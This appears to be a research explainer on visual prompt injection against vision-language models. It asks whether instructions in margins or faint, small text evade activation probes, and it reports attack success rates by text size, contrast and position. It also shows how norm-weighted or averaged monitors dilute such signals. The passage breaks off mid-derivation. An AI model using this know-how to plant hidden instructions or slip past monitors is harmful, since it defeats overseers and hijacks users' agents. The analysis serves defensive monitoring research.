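# Can content in low-salience parts of an image evade activation-based monitors?

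## How a vision-language model reads an image, and four meanings of salience

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions, such as mouse clicks. People use these models to describe photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and operate computers, where the model repeatedly receives a screenshot and picks the next click. Much of this material comes from strangers, who can put text or patterns in a web page or an email attachment to change what the model does. An inconspicuous spot, such as a margin, a corner or a stretch of background, may be enough.

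Some developers monitor a model's internal computations, as well as its output, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists small detectors that do this as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy such detectors in its Gemini models. The UK government's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. Engineers also make models faster by discarding the parts of an image that some rule ranks as unimportant. Both monitoring and discarding depend on a measure of what matters in an image, and an attacker may be able to exploit content that the measure ranks low but the model still acts on.

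### From screenshot to visual tokens

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba with downloadable weights, makes a convenient example because researchers have both attacked it and built detectors for it. Take a screenshot of a web page, scaled to 448 by 448 pixels. The software cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 32 rows of 32 *image patches*, or 1,024 in all. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and lets patches exchange information, so that the vector for one patch also reflects some of its surroundings. A smaller network, the merger, then joins each block of two by two patches into a single vector and projects it into the space that the language model uses for words. What comes out is a *visual token*. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the count as

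tokens = (height × width) / (14 × 14 × 4)

which for this screenshot is 256, each token covering 28 by 28 pixels.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces the same two-by-two merger from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL starts from 16-pixel patches, so it would turn the same screenshot into 196 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

A margin that looks thin can take up a large share of an image's tokens. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) puts a 28-pixel picture frame around photographs at this resolution. The frame is one token wide but occupies 60 of the 256 tokens, so what a person takes for decoration makes up 23% of the language model's visual input.

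Resizing an image can also make text unreadable before any network runs. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,792 to 448 pixels wide reduces 12-pixel-high letters to 3 pixels, too small to read. Recent Qwen models accept images of varying size and produce more tokens for larger ones, so the same footnote may be legible in one deployment but not in another.

### Activations and attention

The language model receives the 256 visual tokens together with the user's text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that their vectors take places in the context just as word vectors do. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Each token position has a running vector, 3,584 numbers long in this model, and every layer adds the result of its computation to that vector.

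An *activation* is the set of numbers at one layer and one token position, for example the 3,584 numbers that represent the screenshot's bottom-left corner after layer 14. Across all layers, the 256 visual tokens produce about 25.7 million such numbers, so any practical monitor has to use a small selection or a summary of them.

*Attention* is the operation by which one token gathers information from others. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write it out for models of this type. The token doing the gathering, *i*, produces a query vector *q*; every candidate source, *j*, produces a key vector *k*; and the attention score is

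score(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the key vector. The dot product is large when query and key point the same way, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The model then adds up information from the sources in those proportions. When the model processes the word "bird", for instance, the patches that show the bird should get most of the weight.

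Each patch has many attention scores rather than one, because every layer contains several attention heads that run this calculation separately with their own learned queries and keys. Molmo 7B-D, another open model, has 784 heads. A patch that gets almost no attention from 780 of them can still supply decisive information through the other four.

A token can gather information only from positions before it. The image usually comes before the user's question, so the activations at the image positions cannot reflect that question. Content in the margin can change the answer only if attention carries information about it to the text positions that follow. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the entire input, and that the model computes its next word there. A detector that reads only the image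 positions may therefore classify the same screenshot differently from one that reads only the last position.

### Probes, monitors, pruning and two kinds of attack

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without altering the model. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation *x* by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1:

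probe score = σ(w · x + b)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. The probe is trained on activations from labelled examples until its scores separate the two classes. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained probes to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary requests. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) makes this point about a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Gemini work, which concerned text prompts, the best probe made fewer weighted errors than a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

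An *activation monitor* is a probe, or a set of probes, that raises an alarm while the model runs. A score above a threshold chosen by the operators triggers a response. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running probes on live systems, lets a probe either stop the model's reply partway or record its result without delaying the reply.

*Token pruning* means discarding visual tokens ranked as unimportant to save computation. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40% of the visual tokens entering the models tested carried no information specific to the image, and that removing them did not lower performance.

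A *typographic attack* misleads a model with readable text in the image. The classic example is an object with a sticker naming a different object. *Visual prompt injection* places instructions in the image so that the model obeys them instead of its user. For example, a sentence in the margin of a web page could divert a shopping agent to another product. *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) presents visual prompt injection as an extension of typographic attacks, made possible because models can now follow whole sentences rather than only recognise words.

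### Four things "low-salience" can mean

In the everyday sense, a region has low salience if people overlook it, which eye trackers can measure. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs and divided each photograph into a grid of 196 squares. The viewers' gaze was as concentrated as if they had looked at about 18 of the squares in one task and 26 in the other, whereas a model takes in all 196 at once.

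Models are also unreliable at predicting what people miss. *UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) asked nine models available in April 2026 to predict where people look on 1,980 screenshots and posters, and compared the answers with eye tracking from 62 viewers. Over seven seconds of viewing, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached a correlation of 0.408, while UI-TARS 1.5, which ByteDance built to operate interfaces, reached 0.086. For the first second, no model exceeded 0.227. The experiment does not show which regions the models themselves rely on. These results suggest that an agent acting on a line of small print has little basis for suspecting that its user never noticed the line.

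In a second sense, a region is low-salience when other tokens give it low attention scores. This only partly overlaps with human salience. Christian and colleagues compared the attention maps of Qwen3.5 9B with their recordings of people's gaze. The best-matching of the 128 heads reached 76% of the level at which people agree with one another in one task and 66% in the other. Those figures fell to 54% and 32% after the researchers corrected for people's tendency to look at the middle of any picture. The typical head agrees with people less than this one does.

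Attention is also an imperfect guide to which visual tokens the model's answers depend on. Kang and colleagues found that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, get high attention scores whatever word the model is processing, even though they are unrelated to that word. Removing those tokens did not significantly worsen the model's answers.

A third measure is the activation norm, the length of the activation vector, which researchers often take to show how strongly a token is firing. Norm and attention also diverge. Fan and colleagues report that tokens with abnormally high norms in the vision encoder do not later receive high attention in the language model, and some high-norm tokens represent plain background.

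Finally, a region may be low-salience to a probe, meaning that the probe gives its tokens low scores. These scores depend on what the probe learned to detect. For example, a probe for cyberattack requests can correctly give a low score to a line that tells an agent to forward an email, even though that line may be hostile in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect.

The four meanings of salience can give different results for the same text. Suppose a line of pale grey text in the bottom margin of the screenshot tells an agent to do something its user did not ask for. The line fills the lowest row of the grid, 16 of the 256 tokens. The user is reading the article above and never notices it. The vision encoder still picks up the letters, because their pixel values differ from the background's. As the model composes its answer, a few attention heads put heavy weight on those 16 tokens, but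 the average over all heads stays low. The tokens' norms are middling, lower than those of some blank patches next to them. A probe for harmful requests gives the tokens low scores, because the action would be innocuous if the user had asked for it.

So the line has low human salience, a low average attention score despite a few high ones, an ordinary norm and a low probe score, yet the agent still follows it. A probe for injected instructions may give the 16 tokens high scores, but the average over the whole image would barely change. By contrast, a big red banner of random letters would have high human salience and may well trigger a probe, but the agent would carry on with its task.

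### What counts as evading a monitor

The four measures of salience can disagree, so low salience on any one of them does not show that a monitor has failed. Content evades a monitor only if it changes the model's behaviour, compared with the same input without that content, and the monitor raises no alarm at the threshold its operators use.

Studies of evasion need to measure both the model's behaviour and the probe's response on the same inputs, but a study can easily cover just one. Bissenali and colleagues measured behaviour. Averaged over nine models, their frames raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.05 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result doesn't show whether a given probe would fire on the framed photographs. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested a probe on a web agent that ran on Qwen2.5-VL, with labels that record whether an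 injected text was present, not whether the agent acted on it. A miss on this test might therefore be a successful evasion, or the probe might have missed text that had no effect on the agent.

When a monitor stays quiet about content in an image, one of three things has usually happened.

The model may never have read the content, because the text was too small or the model reads text poorly. In that case the content is harmless. Kimura and colleagues wrote instructions into a white margin above 500 images and tried them on five models of the time. GPT-4V dropped its task and correctly carried out the injected one in 15.8% of cases, while LLaVA-1.5 did so in 0.6%. Across the five models, the attack's success rate correlated at 0.861 with scores on a separate test of reading text in images. Five models are a small sample, and general ability probably explains part of the pattern, but the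 direction is plausible. This is worrying, because the weaker models were safer partly due to their poor reading, which developers are working hard to improve.

Alternatively, the system may have discarded the content before the language model used it, as can happen with token pruning. If no trace of the content remains, the monitor is correct not to flag it. But dropping a patch's token does not guarantee that every trace of the patch is gone, because the vision encoder has already exchanged information between patches.

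The remaining possibility, and the only one that counts as evasion, is that the model used the content but the monitor gave it too little weight. This could happen because the probe learned to detect something else, because it reads positions that the information has not reached, or because it combines many token scores in a way that hides a few high scores. Kramár and colleagues found this last problem in long text prompts, where averaging diluted the signal from a short harmful passage, and they redesigned their probes to counter it.

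The alarm log alone is not enough to tell these situations apart. Running the model with and without the content shows whether the content had any effect. If it had none, checking which tokens remained after pruning helps show whether the model failed to read the content or never received it.

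## Why a patch's activation strength does not show how much it matters

A monitor that condenses hundreds of visual tokens into one score needs a rule for how much each token counts. If it weights tokens by activation norm, then in many vision encoders it gives the most weight to patches of sky, wall or blank page. The norm is still an appealing choice because it takes almost no computation and seems to show how strongly the model responds to a patch.

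### High-norm tokens in plain background

Most vision encoders are vision transformers, in which every patch can attend to every other. Many have one extra position, the *summary token* (CLS token in the literature), which corresponds to no patch and comes to represent the whole image. Most of the research concerns two families of encoder, CLIP and DINOv2. OpenAI trained the original CLIP to match images with their captions, and OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone.

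In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norms of output tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of tokens exceeded 150, and these outliers had roughly ten times the norm of the others. They were on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, typically uniform background. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40 and after a third of the training run, and they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes.

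To learn what the outliers contained, the researchers trained simple linear probes that each saw a single token:

| What the probe predicted | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Object class, ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
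| Model of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

So a token that probably came from empty background held little information about its own patch but a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their content and reuse their positions to store information about the whole image. When they added a few blank tokens, called *registers*, to the input during training, the outliers disappeared from the image patches.

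*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that the outliers in a small OpenCLIP model appear at layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons fire strongly on them. Copying those neurons' peak activation to another position and setting it to zero everywhere else could move the outliers to any chosen patch, or into an extra token outside the image. Silencing the neurons lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers at some position.

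Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that in the second-largest DINOv2 model, the background patches that later become outliers first receive an unusual amount of information from the summary token. At layer 15, 40% of their attention goes to that token, and their norms rise sharply only around layer 17. When the researchers prevented patches from attending to the summary token, the average norm of the affected patches fell from 523 to 124. This is strong evidence that attention to the summary token contributes to the high norms, but 124 is still two and a half times the norm of ordinary background patches, so something else contributes too.

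The pattern does not hold for every architecture. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2 and found outliers in some much smaller models too. But in one model that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, the position of high-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly, and these tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for identifying the object. The paper also reports patches in the second-largest DINOv2 that dominated the attention map but had unremarkable norms at the final output. Ma and colleagues measured that model one layer earlier, because its norms drop sharply in the last layer, and found that such patches had about ten times the norm of ordinary background. The difference in layer probably explains the mismatch. A patch can therefore look extreme or ordinary depending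 on which layer a monitor reads.

### The dispute over image-specific information

Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the outliers are independent of the image, since high-norm tokens from unrelated pictures point in almost exactly the same direction. That seems hard to reconcile with a probe that can recognise an aircraft from one of these tokens.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) showed that both observations can be true. It examined the largest DINOv2 model with registers, where the registers take over the outliers' role. The highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, where 1 means an identical direction. But a few of its dimensions held very large values that hardly varied between images, and those dimensions determined the similarity score.

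A little arithmetic shows how much such a figure can hide. Suppose the token for one image is *s + a* and the token for another is *s + b*, where *s* is a large shared part and *a* and *b* are equally long, image-specific parts at right angles to *s* and to each other. Then

cosine similarity = |s|² / (|s|² + |a|²)

If *s* is 30 times as long as *a*, this comes to 900/901, or 0.9989. The tokens look nearly identical by this measure, even though the parts specific to each image have nothing in common.

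A token's norm mostly reflects huge dimensions that carry little information about the image, while the informative part of the vector is small and easy to miss. The network can still use that part. Before each attention step, it rescales every token, which shrinks the huge dimensions, and the learned maps that produce queries, keys and values can ignore them. A linear probe can likewise give them zero weight.

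Lappe and Giese used the same model to warn that attention maps can mislead. In the model's largest version, the image summary depended mainly on the registers. For one example image, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full result, so the two were almost unrelated. An attention map over the patches looked clean and sensible, but it did not show where the summary came from.

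### What this does to a monitor that weights by norm

In the screenshot with 256 visual tokens, 16 tokens cover a line of pale grey text in the bottom margin. Suppose that five blank patches elsewhere, about the proportion of outliers that Darcet and colleagues found, have ten times the ordinary norm. A plain average gives the text 6.3% of the total weight. Weighting each token by its norm reduces that to 5.3% and gives the five blank patches 17%. Weighting by the square of the norm gives the text 2.1% and the blank patches 67%. A monitor that used only the five highest-norm tokens would exclude the text entirely. Mild norm weighting therefore reduces the text's weight only a little, but the loss grows quickly as the rule favours high-norm tokens more strongly.

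A high norm can even coincide with *less* influence. Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on top. The word fooled the model in 50.5% of cases. They then located the text with separate software and moved the model's high-norm outliers onto those patches, giving them the highest norms in the image. The attack's success rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). A patch that becomes an outlier loses its own content, so the word no longer affected the model's answer. A monitor that ranked patches by norm would still have put these patches first.

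The other consequence is that, if background tokens store information about the whole image, evidence of an injected instruction may turn up in tokens far from the instruction. A probe on a few outliers might then detect content from anywhere in the picture, but a monitor that scores each region separately, or reports the highest-scoring patch as the source of the trouble, would be less reliable. It is uncertain how often this happens with written words, because the probes in these studies recovered the main object, and nobody in this line of work checked whether a footnote's wording also gets copied into the background. Such copying is plausible because written words reach the summary token, and background patches take information from there.

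### How an encoder gets from letters to meaning

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in CLIP this happens. They overlaid photographs from 100 classes with the name of a wrong class, placed at a random position in each image. At every layer they trained two probes on the summary token, one to identify the pictured object and one to identify the written word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and ended above 99% accuracy in every model tested. A monitor that read the summary token in an early layer would therefore find almost no trace of the written word, however large the letters.

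The attention layers were adding this information, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible. They put text in the bottom two rows of patches on 10,000 photographs that had contained little text, and computed for each head

text score = attention from the summary token to text patches / attention from the summary token to all patches

added up over the images. Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word probe started to improve only after the layers that contained them.

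A high score shows where a head attends, but it doesn't prove that the head matters. The team therefore switched heads off one by one, starting with the highest score. Switching a head off removed its contribution to the summary token and left the patch tokens unchanged. They kept a head off if accuracy on the attacked photographs improved, and stopped before accuracy on clean photographs fell by one percentage point. The final sets of switched-off heads contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

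Switching them off raised accuracy on the overlaid photographs by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. On real photographs of objects with sticky notes attached, the gain ranged from 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on clean photographs mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest drop was 1.7 points, on aircraft. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading labels had cut accuracy by up to 22%, and the method recovered most of that loss.

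The drawback is that the summary token largely loses access to text in the image. This is acceptable in a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions, but not in an agent that works from screenshots, which needs to read that text.

The highest-scoring head in the smallest model pays more attention to patches when the image contains text. Its activity on the supposedly text-free photographs fell into two clusters, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the images in the higher cluster. As a detector of overlaid text, this head reached an AUC of 0.887 (the chance that a random attacked image scores above a random clean one). A trained linear classifier reached 1.0 on the same task, but it was probably worse at detecting text in general, because it had learned the look of the artificial overlay and missed much of the real writing in the original photographs.

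### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs class labels to check accuracy after each head. Two 2026 papers from a group at the University of Virginia remove most of that requirement by examining what a head passes on as well as where it attends.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) draw thousands of random directions in each head's output space. For each direction, they calculate which patches would push the output further in that direction if they received more attention. Most directions give a diffuse pattern, but in a reading head some respond almost exclusively to patches with letters. The method uses 1,280 images with text added at known positions and takes less than a minute. Averaged over five CLIP models, it raised accuracy under attack to between 72% and 79% on four test sets,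 compared with 67% to 73% for Dyslexify given the same small amount of data.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, replaces random directions with learned ones. The researchers train a sparse dictionary for each head, a set of features of which only a few are active for any image. They then collect the images that activate each feature most and measure how similar those images are, a "clarity score" that requires neither labels nor added text. The top images for a Siamese cat feature look alike, while those for a brand name feature include a lens, a poster and a shop front that share only the lettering. Heads with many features whose top images look dissimilar are likely to be reading heads. A second score measures how much text patches contribute to each feature's activation.

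The table gives accuracy at naming the pictured object, in percent, averaged over the same five CLIP models:

| Intervention | Clean photographs | Mixed real and synthetic text | Sticky notes | Signs edited into photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix (learned from labelled images) | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
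| Heads chosen by clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, off only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

Defense-Prefix is an older method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text prompt. Another approach suppresses individual features of whole layers instead of heads, and according to Liu and colleagues, its published results are about as good as Defense-Prefix's. Choosing the right heads matters in CLIP. Suppressing twenty random sets of the same number of heads changed accuracy under attack by −5 to +8 points on average, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4 to 12 points.

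The result in the last row qualifies the case against activation strength. For each reading head, the researchers recorded the usual size of its contribution to the summary token on text-free images, and switched the head off only when its contribution rose well above that level. This kept most of the protection and barely affected performance on clean images. The norm of one head's output, compared with that head's own baseline, was a useful sign of text, whereas the norm of a whole token mixes everything the network has written there, most of it irrelevant to the question.

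These heads respond to the shape of writing more than to its meaning. Scrambled letters and real words produced similar rankings of heads, with rank correlations of 0.98 in a small CLIP model and 0.79 in a larger one. In the small model, even plain borders identified the useful heads about as well as words did, so some of the heads that seem to read text may just respond to things at the edge of the image. An alarm based on these heads would go off for any caption or logo, whether or not the text was hostile.

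### Can a small word outweigh its area?

Attention makes this possible, because a head divides its weight by how well each patch matches its query, with no regard for area. Suppose one token out of 256 contains a word, and a reading head gives it a raw score 6 points above all the others. After the softmax, that token's share is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 255) = 403 / 658 ≈ 61%

So a patch that covers 0.4% of the image supplies most of what this head passes on. A single token can also hold the content. When Fan and colleagues fitted text into one image patch, its token still carried the characters into the language model, and such tokens often held both an object's identity and its colour.

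Measured effects on behaviour involve larger text. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the writing that fooled CLIP half the time took up around 10% of the picture. In the photographs with edited-in signs, the edit changed a median of 11.5% of the pixels, and the five CLIP models named the written word instead of the object in 31% to 37% of cases. These words had far more influence than their share of the image would suggest, but a tenth of a picture is still a substantial area. The watermark experiment shows only that a reading head can pick up marginal text. It did not test whether the watermarks changed the model's answer.

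### Evidence from complete models

Nearly all of these results come from standalone encoders, mostly CLIP and DINOv2. A complete vision-language model passes many or all of the patch tokens to a language model, which may use them quite differently than CLIP's summary token does.

Tests of whether high-norm tokens matter give conflicting results. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced these tokens from LLaVA's encoder into its language model. Each image had three to five of them, and each token received 1.13% of the attention from the model's answer, about seven times as much as an ordinary visual token. Decoding the tokens from photographs of cats mostly produced words related to cats. The model did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole when the high-norm tokens were its only visual input, but removing them improved its answers to questions about local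 detail.

Fan and colleagues found that the language model makes little use of these tokens. They also found that the tokens were nearly identical across 1,000 images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and took this as a sign that the tokens carry no real information about the picture. Lappe and Giese's analysis shows why that inference is weak. The removal test is better evidence: LLaVA-1.5 averaged 52.7 on a set of benchmarks with the tokens and 52.8 without them. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result in a related LLaVA model. They moved the outliers into an extra token that the language model never received, and the model's average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

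These findings are consistent if the high-norm tokens hold a rough summary of the image that other tokens also contain. That summary would be enough to answer easy questions, and the model could answer most others without it. The two teams' findings about attention still conflict, perhaps partly because they used different norm cut-offs. The attention maps in Jiang and colleagues' LLaVA model support Luo and colleagues' finding. Whichever team is right about attention, a monitor that favoured high encoder norms would concentrate on tokens that the model can do without.

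The encoder's reading heads also matter less in complete models. Liu and colleagues switched them off in three model families and asked questions about photographs with misleading text. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 48.2% to 49.8% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It did not change in the larger InternVL3.5. The follow-up paper added a control that weakens even these gains. On easy and medium questions, switching off random heads in the same layers helped about as much. The choice of heads made a difference only on the hard questions, and that difference was 28 correct answers in 3,166.

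Hufe and colleagues anticipated this. Their method stops written words from reaching the summary token, but a model like LLaVA also uses the patch tokens, where the letters remain. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that skipping the language model's own processing of the visual tokens barely changed its performance on text-reading tasks. The characters are evidently already usable when they reach the language model, and later text positions can use them directly.

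Other attention heads, inside the language model, pick up the text. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, identified heads that consistently focus on the region containing the correct text while the model writes its answer. Redirecting those heads' attention could improve the model's answers to questions about text in images. They proposed that these heads are separate from the ones that copy words from a written prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), however, found that in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL the small sets of heads that transcribe text from images overlap with those that retrieve and copy ordinary text. If the overlap is general, switching off the reading heads in a complete vision-language model would damage much more than its ability to read text in images. Monitoring those heads would avoid this damage, but their activity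 would look much the same whether the model was transcribing an invoice for its user or picking up an instruction from the margin.

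## How text size, contrast and position change its effect on a model

The heads that read text can pick up a line in the margin only if its letters are still legible when they reach the model. For an attack to work, the model must also treat the line as an instruction to follow, rather than as part of the page. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the look of the text matters in three commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 100 document images, to each of which the researchers had added one line of text, along with a user's ordinary question about the document. The attack succeeded only if the model called a particular software tool with exactly the arguments the attacker wanted.

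By default, the line ran along the top of the image on an opaque black background, at a size that fitted the whole sentence onto one line. The researchers then changed one property at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent:

| Added line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| In the centre | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| On the left | 1 | 14 | 36 |
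| On the right | 7 | 6 | 45 |
| 24-pixel text | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| 16-pixel text | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 12-pixel text | 12 | 34 | 71 |
| 8-pixel text | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| Contrast reduced (background 128, where 0 is black) | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| Contrast low | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| Background almost the colour of the page (238) | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped obeying tiny or faint text. The data can't show that they stopped completely, because with 100 tasks per condition, even zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Gemini hardly reacted to size or contrast. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with the smallest text and 77% with the faintest, both within sampling error of the 85% at default settings, and the results in between show no trend. Only position made a clear difference to Gemini, and the attack still worked more than a third of the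 time when the text was on the left.

The default line was easy to see, so the 47% and 85% rates do not apply to inconspicuous text. The tests also do not cover text that is small, pale and at the edge all at once, as a real footnote would be. The researchers tuned the wording for each model but do not state whether they retuned it for each condition. If they reused wording that suited the default, the low figures understate what an attacker could achieve with faint text.

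### Why small text stops working

A lowercase "e" has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so drawing it cleanly takes at least five rows of pixels. In common sans-serif fonts, lowercase letters are about half as tall as the nominal font size, so a 10-pixel font has just enough rows. A 6-pixel font has only about three, so letters such as "e", "a" and "s" begin to merge. Grey pixels along the letters' edges preserve some detail, so the limit is not sharp.

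Small text also puts more characters into each token. On a page full of 6-pixel text, the 32-by-32-pixel square behind one Qwen3-VL token holds four or five lines of about ten letters each, so one vector has to represent nearly fifty characters. At 12 pixels, the square holds about twelve. A single line in an empty margin is easier to read because each token covers only letters from that line.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found a threshold close to where the pixel count would put it. The three researchers, who work at Cisco, drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes, and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. These are the shares of requests that the models complied with, in percent:

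| Request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel text | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8-pixel text | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10-pixel text | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20-pixel text | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28-pixel text | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed as ordinary text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Compliance rises steeply as text grows to about 10 pixels, then levels off. Above that size the models can evidently read the text, and the remaining differences come from how often they refuse. GPT-4o complied with more than a third of the requests when they were typed but fewer than 8% when they appeared in an image.

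The minimum effective text size also differs between models. At 6 pixels, text already had half of its maximum effect on the small Qwen model but almost none on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that some models were trained more on reading text in images. Another is that some systems shrink large images more than others before the encoder receives them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which images would work. They used embedding models, which turn pictures and text into vectors in a shared space, and measured the distance between the picture of a request and the request itself:

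distance = ‖ image vector / |image vector| − text vector / |text vector| ‖

A short distance means that the embedding model gives the picture and the words in it similar embeddings. Across the twelve font sizes, distance and compliance had correlations between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Much of this correlation comes from the two smallest sizes. Without them, the correlation based on one of the two embedding models weakens to about −0.57 for Qwen3-VL and reverses from −0.73 to about +0.80 for Claude. Distance is therefore a reasonable sign of whether text is legible, but a poor predictor of whether a model will comply with legible text.

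In photographs of real surroundings, the minimum text size that affects a model depends on how far away the text is. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put signs with instructions into two simulated environments and varied how much of the camera's view the sign covered (the text itself covered less). When the sign covered 13% of the view, the attack succeeded in 72% to 98% of cases on six models from 2024. At 5%, success ranged from 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84% for GPT-4o. At 3%, the highest success rate was 38%, and half the results were 0%. Success also declined in tests with a real camera vehicle, from between 81% and 99% at one metre to between 5% and 36% at five metres.

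Text that covers less than 3% of an image can still change what a model does. A full-width line of 8-pixel text covers less than 1% of a page that is 1,000 pixels tall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed such lines about three-quarters of the time. The effect depends on how many pixels the model receives for each letter, which the text's share of the image area doesn't measure.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

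The attack on Opus 4.7 worked in 12% of cases with 12-pixel text, 24% with 16-pixel text and 32% with 24-pixel text, so its success did not depend only on whether the text was large enough to read. In the Cisco study, increasing the text size above 10 pixels made almost no difference. The experiments' designs probably explain much of this contrast. In the Cisco study, the text was the whole image and the model's only task was to follow it, as the user had asked. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model also had a page of print to read and the user's question to answer, so a more prominent line may have been more likely to influence it.

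*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) describes an older test that separates reading from obeying more directly. Zhu added instructions to a photograph of a tiger and showed it to a range of models. All of them could report what the text said when asked, but only the largest, including GPT-4 and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, followed a simple instruction in it. One photograph is thin evidence, but it adds to the correlation Kimura and colleagues found between reading ability and successful attacks by showing that a model can read an injected instruction without following it.

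Chen and colleagues did not ask their models to transcribe the 8-pixel or near-invisible lines, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed to read them or read them and continued with the user's task. If the models did read the lines, their activations might well contain the instruction, and a monitor that raised an alarm would have correctly detected it even though the attack had failed.

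### Why faint text can survive

Lowering the contrast of text does something different from shrinking it. An encoder's first step is to multiply a patch's pixel values by a matrix of learned weights, *W*. Suppose the patch consists of a background *b* plus letters *l* at strength *c*. Then

W(b + c·l) = Wb + c·Wl

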